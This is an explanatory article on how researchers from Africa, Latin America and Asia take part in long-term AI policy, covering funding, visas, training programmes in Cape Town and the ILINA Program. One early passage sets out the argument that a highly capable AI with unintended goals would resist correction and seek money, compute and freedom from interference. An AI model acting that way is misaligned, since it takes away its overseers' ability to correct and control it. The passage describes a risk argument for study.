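# Researchers from the Global South in long-term AI policy: what holds them back and what they contribute

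## What long-term AI policy is and who counts as the Global South

Long-term AI policy is research and advice on laws, norms and institutions that aim to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The field took shape in the 2000s and 2010s around a few universities, think tanks and donors in Oxford, London, the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington. Most of its researchers still work in the United States and Europe, and they write mostly about those places and China. In the 2020s, people from Africa, Latin America and other parts of Asia began to join in small numbers. Some set up research groups at home, and others moved to the established centres.

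### What the field covers

AI governance is the wider term, which Clarke (2022), in *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, used for work that brings about norms, policies, laws and institutions that will affect what AI does to society. Clarke called the part of this work motivated by concern for AI's very long-term impacts "longtermist". Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future, including for people not yet born, is a key moral priority of our time.

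Motive is an awkward way to define the field, though. One reader replied to Clarke that very few people at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank on several of Clarke's lists, worked from anything like a longtermist view. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, also points out that researchers come to the subject with many different motivations. It is simpler to define long-term AI policy by what it tries to prevent than by its authors' moral philosophy.

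Much of the work concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, and what those companies depend on. They need compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, and they have relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and developers train the model on those judgements. Some researchers ask whether companies should release open-weight models, whose trained parameters others can download, run and alter, since nobody can recall them afterwards. Others study AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks, or benefit sharing, which covers arrangements that give other countries access to AI systems, compute or the income from them. Much effort also goes into field-building, which means recruiting, training and funding people to work on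 the subject.

Public debate about AI in poorer countries is mostly about topics other than long-term policy. In Latin America the main topics are bias, job losses, surveillance, the extraction of data and dependence on foreign models, according to *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* (2026), a map of the region's organisations by a Brazilian author. Several of these are present harms, which AI systems already in use can cause. A separate body of work, often called "AI for development", covers how AI could help with health, farming or schooling.

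The African Union's continental AI strategy of July 2024 aims for social and economic development, according to Okolo and Raji (2026) in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*. The risks they list from the strategy include electronic waste, carbon emissions, biased systems, unemployment and the erosion of African native knowledge, but not loss of human control over an advanced system.

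Many officials in Africa, Asia and Latin America write AI policy in this broad sense. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, reports that more than half of the national AI strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies. But very few of these officials, or of the researchers who advise them, write about catastrophic risks from AI.

### Why some people fear a catastrophe

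A global catastrophic risk is one that could seriously damage human wellbeing on a global scale. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) briefly makes the case for counting advanced AI as one. Engineers train a neural network on data rather than writing out the rules it follows, and they still cannot fully understand or guide what happens inside it when it makes a decision. Development continues regardless, and the systems' abilities are getting closer to those of humans.

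Abungu and colleagues worry most about "highly capable AI", by which they mean systems that would outperform the best humans at high-level tasks, make and carry out plans, and have strategic awareness (roughly, an understanding of their own position in the world and of what power over it would bring). If such a system pursued a goal that its makers did not intend, it would have reason to resist correction and to gain money, computing power and freedom from interference, since these help with almost any goal. People might then be unable to stop it.

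Each step of the argument can be disputed. Abungu and colleagues, who took it from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and others, asked readers to find it plausible and did not try to prove it. AI could also lead to disaster without escaping human control, for example if people used it to make weapons. Critics who follow the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the emphasis on extinction because they think it draws attention, money and legitimacy away from the harm that existing systems do to marginalised people.

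The two camps overlap in places. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* draws on the idea of "gradual disempowerment", in which small improvements in AI make human participation in the economy, culture and the state less and less necessary until people have little influence left. The Brazilian author sees this as the same dynamic Latin Americans have long described as dependency and the loss of sovereign decision-making, sped up by AI.

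People can accept the worry without being longtermists, because a global disaster in the next few decades would harm people who are alive today, and concern for them is reason enough to prevent it. Longtermists also consider the generations who would otherwise have lived, so they see far larger stakes, which helps explain why longtermist donors took up the subject early.

### Where the boundary of the Global South runs

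The Global South is a loose name for the countries of Africa, Latin America and most of Asia. Some authors prefer "Global Majority". Okolo and Raji use that term for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and "where communities have been racialized into ethnic minority groupings". Their definition is based more on history and race than on present income, but they still have to make an exception for China when they describe how the West holds most of the world's computing resources, data and expertise.

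Whether the Global South appears to be a major developer of AI depends largely on whether it includes China. By September 2023 Americans had built half of the world's 300 large language models and Chinese developers another 40 per cent, according to figures in *Governance Gaps* (2025) by the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank. The South therefore built at least 40 per cent of the models if China is included, but otherwise shares the remaining tenth with Europe, Japan and everyone else. The classification also affects measures of research output, since *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) ranks China first in the world by volume of AI publications, with India also rising.

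Singapore is harder to classify. It is one of the richest countries in the world per person, yet Abungu and colleagues name it alongside India and Brazil as a Global South country that could affect how AI turns out. But *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* calls Kenya the only Global South member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Singapore is also a member, so that claim is true only if Singapore isn't counted as part of the Global South.

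Organisations can also be hard to classify. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales ("observatory of global catastrophic risks") is based in Spain but studies Latin America.

It makes sense to treat China separately when asking who takes part in long-term AI policy. Unlike Kenya or Colombia, China has its own frontier developers and is already studied closely by researchers in Britain and the United States.

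### How the field grew

The organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute started in 2000, later settled in the Bay Area, and worked mainly on the technical side of the problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and academics at Cambridge set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide audience in 2014.

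Funding followed soon after, when Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco funder now called Coefficient Giving, began making grants on AI governance in about 2015. The political scientist Allan Dafoe published a research agenda for the subject at Oxford in 2018 and led the group that became the Centre for the Governance of AI. CSET opened at Georgetown University in Washington in 2019 with a large Open Philanthropy grant, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience opened in London the same year. Two of the companies these researchers most wanted to influence were close by. DeepMind had been in London since 2010, and OpenAI had been in San Francisco since 2015.

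By 2022, according to Clarke, the centres had different focuses. People in the Bay Area concentrated on misalignment, where an AI system's goals differ from what humans want, while those in Washington worked on American policy and the British groups worried about a wider range of dangers. Clarke also listed the European Union and China as hubs, but listed none in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

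Governments became heavily involved in 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit and both Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes. By the time the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, its former staff held posts across the field.

A small field benefits from having its people close together. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues for spreading out, but concedes that drawing people away from the Bay Area, Washington and London could forfeit real benefits. It also says that a local movement has trouble growing without a shared workplace, yet there is little reason to open one in a city where nobody would use it.

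### Counting the people and the papers

No one seems to have done a proper count, by country, of the people working on long-term AI policy. Clarke guessed in 2022 that about 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for the very long term. The number has certainly grown since. By 2025 several hundred people probably worked on the policy side of AI safety, though many of them were not motivated by concern for the very long term.

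The best recent figures by country cover AI safety research as a whole, a broader subject than long-term AI policy. They come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown. ETO's *AI safety* counts articles from 2019 to 2024 by the country of their authors' organisations. The table shows the five leading countries and Singapore, with each country's share of all articles and of the most-cited group.

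| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Share of all articles | Share of most-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 2% |
| Singapore | outside the top ten | – | 3% |

No African or Latin American country appears in the top ten on either measure. India's output grew almost sixteenfold over the period, from a low base, but its articles average 13 citations, compared with 48 for American ones. Singapore produced 165 of the most-cited articles and India 100. The South's visible share of influential work again depends on whether China and Singapore are included, since without them it is only India's 2 per cent.

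ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains the method behind these numbers, using an earlier edition of the data. ETO staff trained a machine-learning model to pick out relevant articles from a very large collection. They used a deliberately broad definition of safety, and the model sometimes includes articles that don't belong. The count covers only work with an English title and abstract. ETO warns that this leaves out articles published only in Chinese, and it must also leave out work that exists only in Spanish, Portuguese or French.

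The earlier edition attributed 30 per cent of about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, or roughly 13,500, to American authors. That is more than the later edition attributes to them for a period with more articles overall, so the data or the classification probably changed between editions. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. An article with authors in two countries also counts once for each country.

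Another indication comes from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and that supplied much of the field's early money and staff. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* found that 34.4 per cent of respondents lived in the United States and 13.5 per cent in the United Kingdom. Low- and middle-income countries made up about 7 per cent, half of it from Brazil, India, China and the Philippines. The movement has spread a little since 2019, when Rethink Priorities' *Geographic Distribution of EAs* put the combined American and British share at 55 per cent, with about 1 per cent each in Africa and South America. The respondents are volunteers and most of them do not work on AI policy, so the survey describes a pool from which the field has often recruited but is weak evidence about the field's own staff.

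### Origin, workplace and subject

People who call the field "Western" may mean that its researchers come from rich countries, work in them, or study them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true of a person or a paper when the others are false.

Mubarak Raji is a Nigerian lawyer who is studying for a doctorate at the University of Illinois and writes about AI governance across the Global Majority. ETO would count his articles as American because of his university, although he comes from the South and writes about it. Abungu and Adan gave affiliations in both Kenya and Cambridge for their 2023 paper, so ETO would count a paper like theirs for both countries.

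Members of a local AI safety group in Buenos Aires study whether people can monitor an AI model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, a question that isn't specific to Argentina. By contrast, a researcher in Oxford who studies Chinese industrial policy is working on a question about a particular country from outside it.

The available counts measure different things. ETO records where authors work, so its data cannot show how many authors at American universities grew up in Lagos or Dhaka. The effective altruism survey asked about both origin and residence in 2024, and 34.1 per cent of respondents living in the United Kingdom came from another country, compared with 12.4 per cent in the United States. Abungu and colleagues' complaint that most assessments concern the United States, China and Europe is about subject matter, so a count of authors could not confirm or refute it.

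Remedies differ in the same way. A fellowship that brings a Kenyan graduate to London diversifies where the field's staff come from, but not where they work. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* describes this as "fitting in" and reports that the region's training efforts still mostly send people abroad. A new institute in Nairobi would change where the work happens, though its staff might still write about American companies. That could be sensible, since these companies build many of the most capable models.

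The field's history and the pull of its existing centres explain part of the concentration, and obstacles such as funding and visas may also keep out people who would otherwise join. It is unclear how much the world loses as a result. If a researcher in Nairobi would reach the same conclusions as one in Oxford, the main harms are unfairness and wasted talent. But policy on advanced AI is worse without her if she would notice risks that researchers in Oxford miss, or could persuade governments that would not listen to them.

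## Obstacles to entry: South African training programmes, funding, visas and computing power

The organisers of two South African training programmes have published figures on who took part and what happened next, which help show what keeps people out of the field. One programme was a week-long student camp in November 2024, and the other was a three-month research fellowship in early 2026. Both covered AI safety as a whole, not only policy, but people who want to work on policy apply to many of the same funders and need the same visas.

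### Condor Camp South Africa

Condor Camp started in Brazil as a residential course for university students curious about AI safety. When its organisers took it to South Africa, 24 people spent a week in career workshops, project work and lectures on governance and preventing misalignment. The plan was for a local group, AI Safety Cape Town, to support them afterwards.

Manifund's *AI Safety Camp South Africa*, a page on a public funding platform, contains the organisers' proposal and final report. The organisers reported that eight participants (33 per cent) went on to apply for entry-level positions, such as a fellowship at the AI developer Anthropic. All eight passed the first screening and two (8 per cent of the camp) reached later stages, but the organisers don't mention anyone getting a post. Six participants worked on new AI safety groups, four at the University of the Witwatersrand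 and two at Stellenbosch University. Two participants (8 per cent) contributed to evaluations for Britain's AI Security Institute. Some people may be counted in more than one of these figures.

The organisers also asked participants, before and after the camp, what stood in the way of their joining the field.

| Worry | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | 15 | 8 |
| Lack of contacts | 11 | 9 |
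| Unclear career path | 11 | 8 |
| Lack of funding | 5 | 10 |

Funding went from the least common of the four worries at the start to the most common at the end. A likely explanation is that a week of lectures can teach the basics of a subject, while students who learn about the field also learn how few paid places it has. The survey can't confirm this because it recorded what people worried about but not why.

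The organisers reported that funding worries rose from 20 to 40 per cent, but these percentages need some care because they imply 25 answers, one more than the number of participants. A question comparing the camp with similar programmes had only 18 answers, so at least six participants skipped it, and they may have liked the camp less than the others did. The average score on that question was 4.06 out of 5, and seven of the 18 gave a 3. The overall rating was higher, at 4.71.

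With so few people, chance could also explain some of the change. Suppose the same people answered both times, and five started to worry about funding while nobody stopped. If people were changing their answers at random, all five changes would go the same way about one time in 16. The fall in worries about knowledge is slightly stronger evidence of a real change, because seven random changes would all go the same way about one time in 64. Both calculations assume that nobody moved the other way, which is the case most favourable to a real change.

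A larger problem is that there is no comparison group. Students who give up a week for a camp on AI safety are already interested in it, and some of the eight would probably have applied for fellowships anyway. The Brazilian organisers tried to address this by asking participants in their latest camp how likely they would have been to achieve similar things without it, and 82 per cent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". But people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, especially after a week they enjoyed. The organisers also followed up two camps after six and twelve months, with a 70 per cent response rate. They reported that 32 per cent of alumni had shifted towards careers in AI safety and that 4 per cent held positions in the field.

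The organisers put the cost of the South African camp at about $61,000, or roughly $2,500 per participant, but the items they list add up to more than $66,000. Their proposal included $8,000 in small grants for participants' projects after the camp. The final accounts don't list these grants, so the camp may have gone ahead without the part of the plan that most directly addressed the worry about funding. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* reports that Condor Camp has since wound down, so a long-term follow-up is unlikely.

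### The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship

The second programme was a fellowship that, unlike the camp, offered paid research. AI Safety South Africa, a non-profit, ran the fellowship in Cape Town from January to April 2026. Its partners included the University of Cape Town and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems and people can cooperate. Fellows received $3,000 a month, private accommodation, workday meals and help with travel, according to the advert, *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*.

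UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised 12 fellowship places at the University of Cape Town, and over 1,000 people applied. The organisers wanted a group of 12 to 15 so that fellows could learn from one another, but they said in an appeal on Manifund that they had money for only six. They eventually took ten, about 1% of applicants.

The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. Six of those eight countries are outside Africa, so at most four fellows came from African countries. The organisers had set out to recruit worldwide, partly to connect Cape Town with researchers elsewhere. Still, places on a programme in Africa do not necessarily go to African researchers.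 The eight mentors the foundation names all worked for institutions outside the continent, including Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto.

The fellows' projects were mostly about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Oscar Duys and Joseph Low built Habermolt, a tool for exploring whether agents can learn people's views and represent them faithfully when deliberating with each other. Omer Abead developed a way to test whether agents can tell when it is appropriate to share private information. Akash Kundu studied when agents cooperate because they are similar to one another. The fellows presented their work to more than 80 guests at the University of Cape Town and met local researchers at a workshop that Stellenbosch University's Policy Innovation Lab helped host. It is too early to know how many will stay in the field or in South Africa.

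An acceptance rate of 1 per cent shows that far more people want paid research places than can have them. It is weaker evidence of how many good African researchers the field is losing, because the applicants included people from Oxford and Stanford, who have other options, and a funded stay in Cape Town will attract some people with only a mild interest in the subject. With so many applicants, the organisers could run a better study than the one at Condor Camp by following those who narrowly missed a place and comparing their careers with those of the fellows.

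### Where the money goes

Each fellow in Cape Town cost about $20,500, a small sum by the standards of the field's main funders. Coefficient Giving, the largest of them, gave about $409 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give about $1 billion in 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The 13 funders in the bulletin's main table expect to give a total of roughly $1.85 billion in 2026, although some of that money is counted twice because funders also give to each other.

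The bulletin sorts this money by funder, not region, but some grants to Africa and Latin America are easy to identify. AI Safety South Africa received $117,000 from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, by a Brazilian author, gives a rough estimate of $800,000 for what the same funder, the region's main one, has spent on building up the field in Latin America. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp Summer Program for Brazilian Students 2024* records a single grant of $652,465. If that estimate is right, about four-fifths of the funder's money for the region went to an organisation that no longer runs camps.

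These sums total about $0.9 million over several years, or 0.2 per cent of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025 alone. The total leaves out Asia and any grants to other African groups, so it is not a proper estimate of the Global South's share. Even if the true figure for Africa and Latin America were ten times higher, it would be only about 2 per cent.

A small share of funding does not prove that funders treat applicants from these regions unfairly. Few people there apply as specialists in catastrophic risk, and a grant goes further because salaries and rents are lower than in San Francisco. Showing unfair treatment would require comparing the success rates of similar proposals from different countries.

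Some funders' rules exclude or disadvantage people because of where they live. Mercor, an American company with a $5 million fund for safety research, accepts only applicants based in the United States or Britain, and the American government's AI Forge programme is open only to American universities. The Foresight Institute strongly preferred applicants who would work in person at its centres in San Francisco or Berlin, though it has now added a smaller one in Cape Town. Other funders are more open. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin has no geographic focus, and the Astralis Foundation, which expects to direct about $100 million this year, funds AI safety work in Asia as well as Europe. One of its grantees is in Singapore.

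Relying on a few foreign funders also makes it harder to find a university or ministry willing to house the work, because local institutions, the Brazilian author writes, are wary of looking like "appendages of someone else's agenda". This reliance also leaves groups exposed when a donor fails. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ended outreach by the region's effective altruists. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, for instance, has had to appeal publicly for money.

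### What job adverts ask for

Employers publish their hiring preferences, which makes them easier to document than funders' preferences. In 2023, Open Philanthropy preferred candidates who specialised in US, EU, British or Chinese policy for its AI governance posts. Abungu and colleagues cited this as a sign of the field's narrow view of the world.

The funder's requirements have changed since then. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, the advert for a round that closed in May 2026, offered remote work in many countries and possible sponsorship for foreigners who needed permission to work in the United States. The team that funds training and recruitment had no strong preference about location, but those hiring for posts on American policy strongly preferred candidates who lived in Washington. A team working on projects for the next few years wanted people in the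 San Francisco Bay Area, with relocation costs paid.

Preferences about expertise have changed less. The AI governance team described experience in American policy as "particularly valuable", and China was the only other country for which it wanted a specialist. A Kenyan expert on the African Union could still apply as a generalist, but that expertise would not match any of the specialist posts.

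Some of this is reasonable. A person hired to build political coalitions in Washington has to meet politicians and their staff, and someone who looks for new founders among the employees of AI companies benefits from living near them. These reasons apply much less to someone who assesses training programmes in Africa or studies international agreements. The posts are also grantmaking jobs, so the advert shows what one large funder wants in its own staff, and the think tanks that hire most policy researchers may want something different.

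### Visas

The organisers of the Cape Town fellowship said they chose the city partly to offer a place to researchers who faced restrictive visa rules elsewhere. They did not say how many applicants these rules affected.

General figures suggest that visas are a real obstacle. In 2024, Schengen countries refused around 46 per cent of short-stay visa applications made in Nigeria, compared with about 15 per cent worldwide, according to the European Commission. The United States has barred most Sudanese citizens from entry since June 2025, so a researcher with only a Sudanese passport could join a programme in Cape Town but would have little chance of attending the same one in California.

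After Canada refused visas to many African researchers who wanted to attend a major machine-learning conference in Montreal in 2018, the organisers of ICLR, another leading conference in the field, chose Addis Ababa for 2020. The pandemic forced the 2020 conference online, and ICLR was eventually held in Kigali in 2023.

None of these figures is specific to AI policy researchers. A visa officer may be more willing to admit a doctoral student with a letter from Oxford than the average applicant, or may suspect that a young graduate plans to stay. A researcher who can't get a visa for a conference misses a chance to meet people, but one who can't get a work permit can lose a job they have already been offered. Coefficient Giving warns applicants that it can't guarantee a visa even if it agrees to sponsor one.

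Moving programmes to Africa does not fully solve the visa problem, since people from other countries may need visas for South Africa too. Condor Camp's accounts list visa agents among its minor expenses.

### Computing power

Much of the work on long-term AI policy consists of reading laws, interviewing officials and writing, for which a laptop and a good internet connection are enough. A shortage of computing power is often used to explain why poorer countries have few AI researchers. But the much-repeated figure from the United Nations Development Programme, that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need, describes people who build AI systems.

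Compute matters more for policy researchers who want to test models themselves, for example to check a company's claims about safety or to see how a model responds in Swahili. It also matters for technical researchers like the fellows in Cape Town. Their organisers budgeted only about $410 per place for compute, or 2 per cent of the cost, but the American cloud company Lambda then provided the computer chips, so the budget doesn't show how much compute the fellows used. The donation shows that a small programme can overcome a lack of compute if it has the right partner.

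Groups without such a partner are worse off. In Buenos Aires, according to the Brazilian author, volunteers do technical safety research in short bursts, often at weekend events, without the computing power or continuity a laboratory would provide. A weekend is seldom long enough to develop an idea beyond a first try.

The gap may be growing. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says the funder has been encouraging the organisations it already supports to ask for larger compute budgets. In October 2026 the chip company Nvidia promised British researchers compute worth $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of the world's large data centres are in rich countries and China, but researchers elsewhere can rent computing power remotely if they have the money, so their obstacle is largely funding.

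### Unpaid work and personal contacts

People who can't find a paid place may start by working unpaid, writing a paper in the evenings or running a reading group in the hope of getting a grant. In any country, those with savings or well-off parents can keep this up for longer. The ILINA Program, an African research group, avoids this problem by paying its trainees stipends, but it can take only a few people. There is little data on how many people give up at this stage. The Condor Camp survey suggests that worry about money is common among newcomers, but it can't show who left for financial reasons.

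Contacts matter partly because much of the funding isn't open to general applications. Only six of the 13 funders in Manifund's main table take them, and those six expect to give about $142 million this year, or 8 per cent of the table's total. Coefficient Giving also invites proposals for certain kinds of work, such as training programmes, so more than 8 per cent of the money is open to applicants. But it finds most of its grants through its own research. Longview Philanthropy, another large funder, mostly does the same. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder that plans to give up to $100 million this year, doesn't respond to most proposals.

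Funders looking for people usually start with those their colleagues already know. This puts someone in Nairobi whom nobody in San Francisco or London has met at a disadvantage, even if the funder has no prejudice against Kenyans. Someone in rural France is also at a disadvantage, but it is probably larger in Nairobi because fewer people there have friends or former classmates in the field.

### How funders judge applicants

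Some practitioners outside the main centres complain that funders look for a known university, a publication record or a recommendation from someone they trust. They want funders to assess applicants' work directly instead, whether it is a draft regulation, an essay or a training course, and to send people to look for talent in places where the field has few contacts.

Evidence for the complaint comes from a discussion of Coefficient Giving's hiring. The funder appealed for more applicants in a 2026 post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. In the comments, a manager there said that generalist roles often suited people straight out of university and named four colleagues as examples. Another commenter pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. This is a sample of four at one organisation, and good candidates may well be more common at those universities. But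 the examples would still matter to a University of Lagos graduate deciding whether to spend a week on the application.

Funders reply that they don't have enough staff to look closely at every applicant. Those in Manifund's main table have roughly 140 people working on AI safety, or one for about every $13 million they expect to give this year. Open Philanthropy (2023) said that its teams felt "pinched", and funding has since grown much faster than staff numbers. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on course for over $1 billion in 2026. It still names staff time as the main limit on its work and expects to keep turning down some good proposals.

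Vetting takes time whatever the size of the grant. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving is responsible for more than $10 million a year on average. That would pay for nearly 490 places like those in Cape Town, but one person could not properly investigate 490 unknown applicants in a year. Giving the money to one organisation with a long record is far quicker, and the process is faster still when the applicant is famous. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, 12 days after their first conversation.

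Credentials are useful to funders because they are quick to check and provide some information about an applicant, even if funders who rely on them overlook many capable people. The disagreement over credentials is partly about how many people are overlooked, and nobody can find that out by looking only at those who got grants.

One commenter on the hiring post questioned whether staff shortages explain so much. He named five well-known safety organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why money was sitting idle. The manager replied that some organisations want money from other sources, some are waiting for a review, and others could use more money well but not well enough to meet the funder's standard. Hiring more staff would not change the last reason, which is a judgement about value.

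More staff might not help newcomers much. The manager expected his team to spend most of the time gained from new hires on strategy and on finding founders for projects the funder wants to see. To free staff for this work, Coefficient Giving had already closed an open call for AI governance proposals. An open call is one of the few ways a stranger can get a funder's attention, so closing it probably hurts applicants with few contacts more than others.

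Smaller funders have tried to fill the gap. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which describes a public database of projects in need of money, argues that small grants suffer most from the shortage of people to assess them. Grantmaking.ai's first round attracted 581 applications and paid out $1 million to 33 projects. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so small grants were limited by a lack of money as well as a lack of staff.

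BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation, has done the most with small grants. By November 2026 it had made 1,276, averaging about $7,200 each, and it decides on the smallest in an average of five days. In September it took over Coefficient Giving's programme for people changing careers. Its speed suggests that careful investigation isn't always necessary for small grants, since a bad one loses only a few thousand dollars. BlueDot also has enough applicants to test part of the practitioners' complaint. It could publish success rates by country, or remove names and universities from the applications some reviewers read and see whether they chose different people.

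## The ILINA Program: an African research group on catastrophic AI risk

The ILINA Program trains African students and graduates to do research on catastrophic risks, mainly those from AI. It ran its first seminar and fellowship in 2022 and has recruited a new group each year since. Its in-person teaching has been in Nairobi, with online places for people elsewhere in Africa.

Cecil Abungu, lead author of the "apparent bystanders" paper, coordinates the programme while studying for a doctorate at Cambridge. He has law degrees from Strathmore in Nairobi and from Harvard, and works on questions such as who should be liable when highly capable AI causes harm, according to his staff profile at the Institute for Law & AI. He also lectured at Strathmore and studied traditional African thought about the long-term future, according to an older profile from the Centre for the Study of Existential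 Risk.

### Who pays for it

Two large grants are on record, both from donors outside Africa. Open Philanthropy recommended $294,000 to Abungu for a research fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for students and recent graduates from across English-speaking Africa. The grant notice doesn't name ILINA, but the organiser and participants match, so the money almost certainly went to the programme. The grant brings Open Philanthropy's identifiable spending on building up the field in Africa and Latin America to about $1.2 million.

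The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the other, larger grant of $369,000 to ILINA from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. The fund awarded $210,000 of this before its evaluators finished their work. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a Californian charity, receives the money on ILINA's behalf.

Twelve evaluators took part in that round, in three groups. Each evaluator estimated how much good an applicant could do with each additional amount of money, and a computer program combined these estimates with Tallinn's own view of whose judgement to trust. ILINA, an African training programme, received less through the group that concentrated on fairness ($79,000) than through the main group ($203,000). The rest of its funding was based on an average of all the evaluators' judgements.

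ILINA's share was about 1 per cent of the $34.3 million the fund recommended that year, but it was more than the $311,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative or the $336,000 for the Singapore AI Safety Hub. The fund recommended $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, but $696,000 of that depended on other donors matching it. ILINA's grant had no such condition. This round shows that an African group with a track record can compete for this money, though it doesn't show who is richer overall, because better-known groups have other donors too.

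### One cohort, from application to publication

The 2024 cohort is the easiest to follow because the ILINA Program (2024) published its timetable in a call for applications. Abungu's team held two information sessions in March and closed applications on 12 April. Undergraduates could apply for just the seminar, in Nairobi or online. Recent graduates who wanted research careers could apply for the fellowship, which included the seminar. The organisers urged people to apply even if they were slightly unsure about their fit, and gave them written advice on choosing a project.

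The seminar was due to last 12 weeks, from mid-June to late August. Fellows then had until late November to work on their own project with a mentor, and had to spend at least 20 hours a week on it. The project could be on AI governance, technical AI alignment, animal welfare, or pandemics and other biological risks. ILINA paid each fellow $3,500.

Twelve weeks at 20 hours a week is 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. That is enough for a first draft, but a publishable paper usually needs more reading, comments from other researchers and several rounds of revision. The call did not require fellows to publish, but those who wanted to would probably have had to continue working unpaid after the stipend ended.

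In February 2025, about three months after the project period, the Washington think tank Brookings (2025) held a webinar to introduce a series of commentaries on AI safety and the Global Majority. The moderator presented Grace Chege, a junior research scholar at ILINA, as the speaker representing Africa. It is unclear whether Chege was a fellow in 2024, or how many of that year's projects became papers.

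ILINA's website links to four publications. *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?*, published by Brookings, considers the suggestion that African researchers could take part in safety work if developers shared their models. The essay cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the largest training runs could cost more than $1 billion by 2027, a sum few African institutions could afford. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, argue that the continent needs its own experts. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published the other two, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* and a shorter companion article. The "apparent bystanders" paper of 2023 predates all four.

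Brookings and the Canadian centre published all four. Their reputations help the work reach officials in Washington and Ottawa, and probably African officials too. But ILINA wants to advise African governments, and it has so far published its most prominent work through North American institutions.

### What fellows earn

ILINA has raised its stipend since 2024 but also asks for more work. The 2026 fellowship paid $5,000 for a weekly seminar from April to June and a project from August to November, according to the *Junior Research Fellowship* advert on an effective altruism website. The advert carries a warning that AI generated its text, so details may be wrong. Applicants needed an undergraduate degree by August. Those on the governance track were expected to have a background in the social sciences or humanities, while the technical track required Python programming and quantitative skills.

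Abungu has also tried to raise stipends much further. In an undated appeal on Manifund, he asked for money to pay each junior research fellow $12,000, in line with other fellowships on existential risk from AI, and to cover shared workspaces and travel to conferences.

The table compares these sums with the Cape Town fellowship. Its hourly figures are based on the assumptions that ILINA's projects last 12 weeks in 2024 and 17 weeks in 2026, at the minimum of 20 hours a week, and that the Cape Town fellows worked 40 hours a week for 13 weeks. They exclude time spent in ILINA's seminars, and including it would lower ILINA's figures.

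| Fellowship | Stipend | Project hours | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA, 2024 | $3,500 | 240 | about $15 |
| ILINA, 2026 | $5,000 | 340 | about $15 |
| ILINA, proposed, with 2026 hours | $12,000 | 340 | about $35 |
| Cape Town, 2026 | $9,000 | 520 | about $17, plus housing and workday meals |

The rise from $3,500 to $5,000 therefore paid for a longer project and left hourly pay about the same. The gap with Cape Town is also smaller per hour than in total, although the free housing there is valuable. A remote, part-time fellowship suits people who have a job or look after relatives, and it requires no visa. But a fellow who has to live on $5,000 from August to November will often need other work, which leaves less time for research.

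In August 2026, the appeal was still $79,950 short of its target, enough for six stipends of $12,000 and some travel. It had raised some money, because Abungu asked the site's staff how to send it to ILINA's Californian sponsor, but the amount is unclear. One supporter, Tzu Kit Chan, wrote that he was betting on Abungu, the founder, because he knew his work and trusted him. Chan's support suggests that an African group can also benefit from its leader's personal contacts.

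Higher stipends also mean fewer fellows unless ILINA gets more money. If it spent the whole $369,000 from Tallinn on stipends, it could pay 73 people at the 2026 rate but only 30 at the proposed one. It also has to pay for staff and events, so the real numbers would be lower. Which rate is better depends on whether ILINA loses good candidates mainly because it has too few places or because those it accepts can't afford to take part.

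### From persuading governments to advising them

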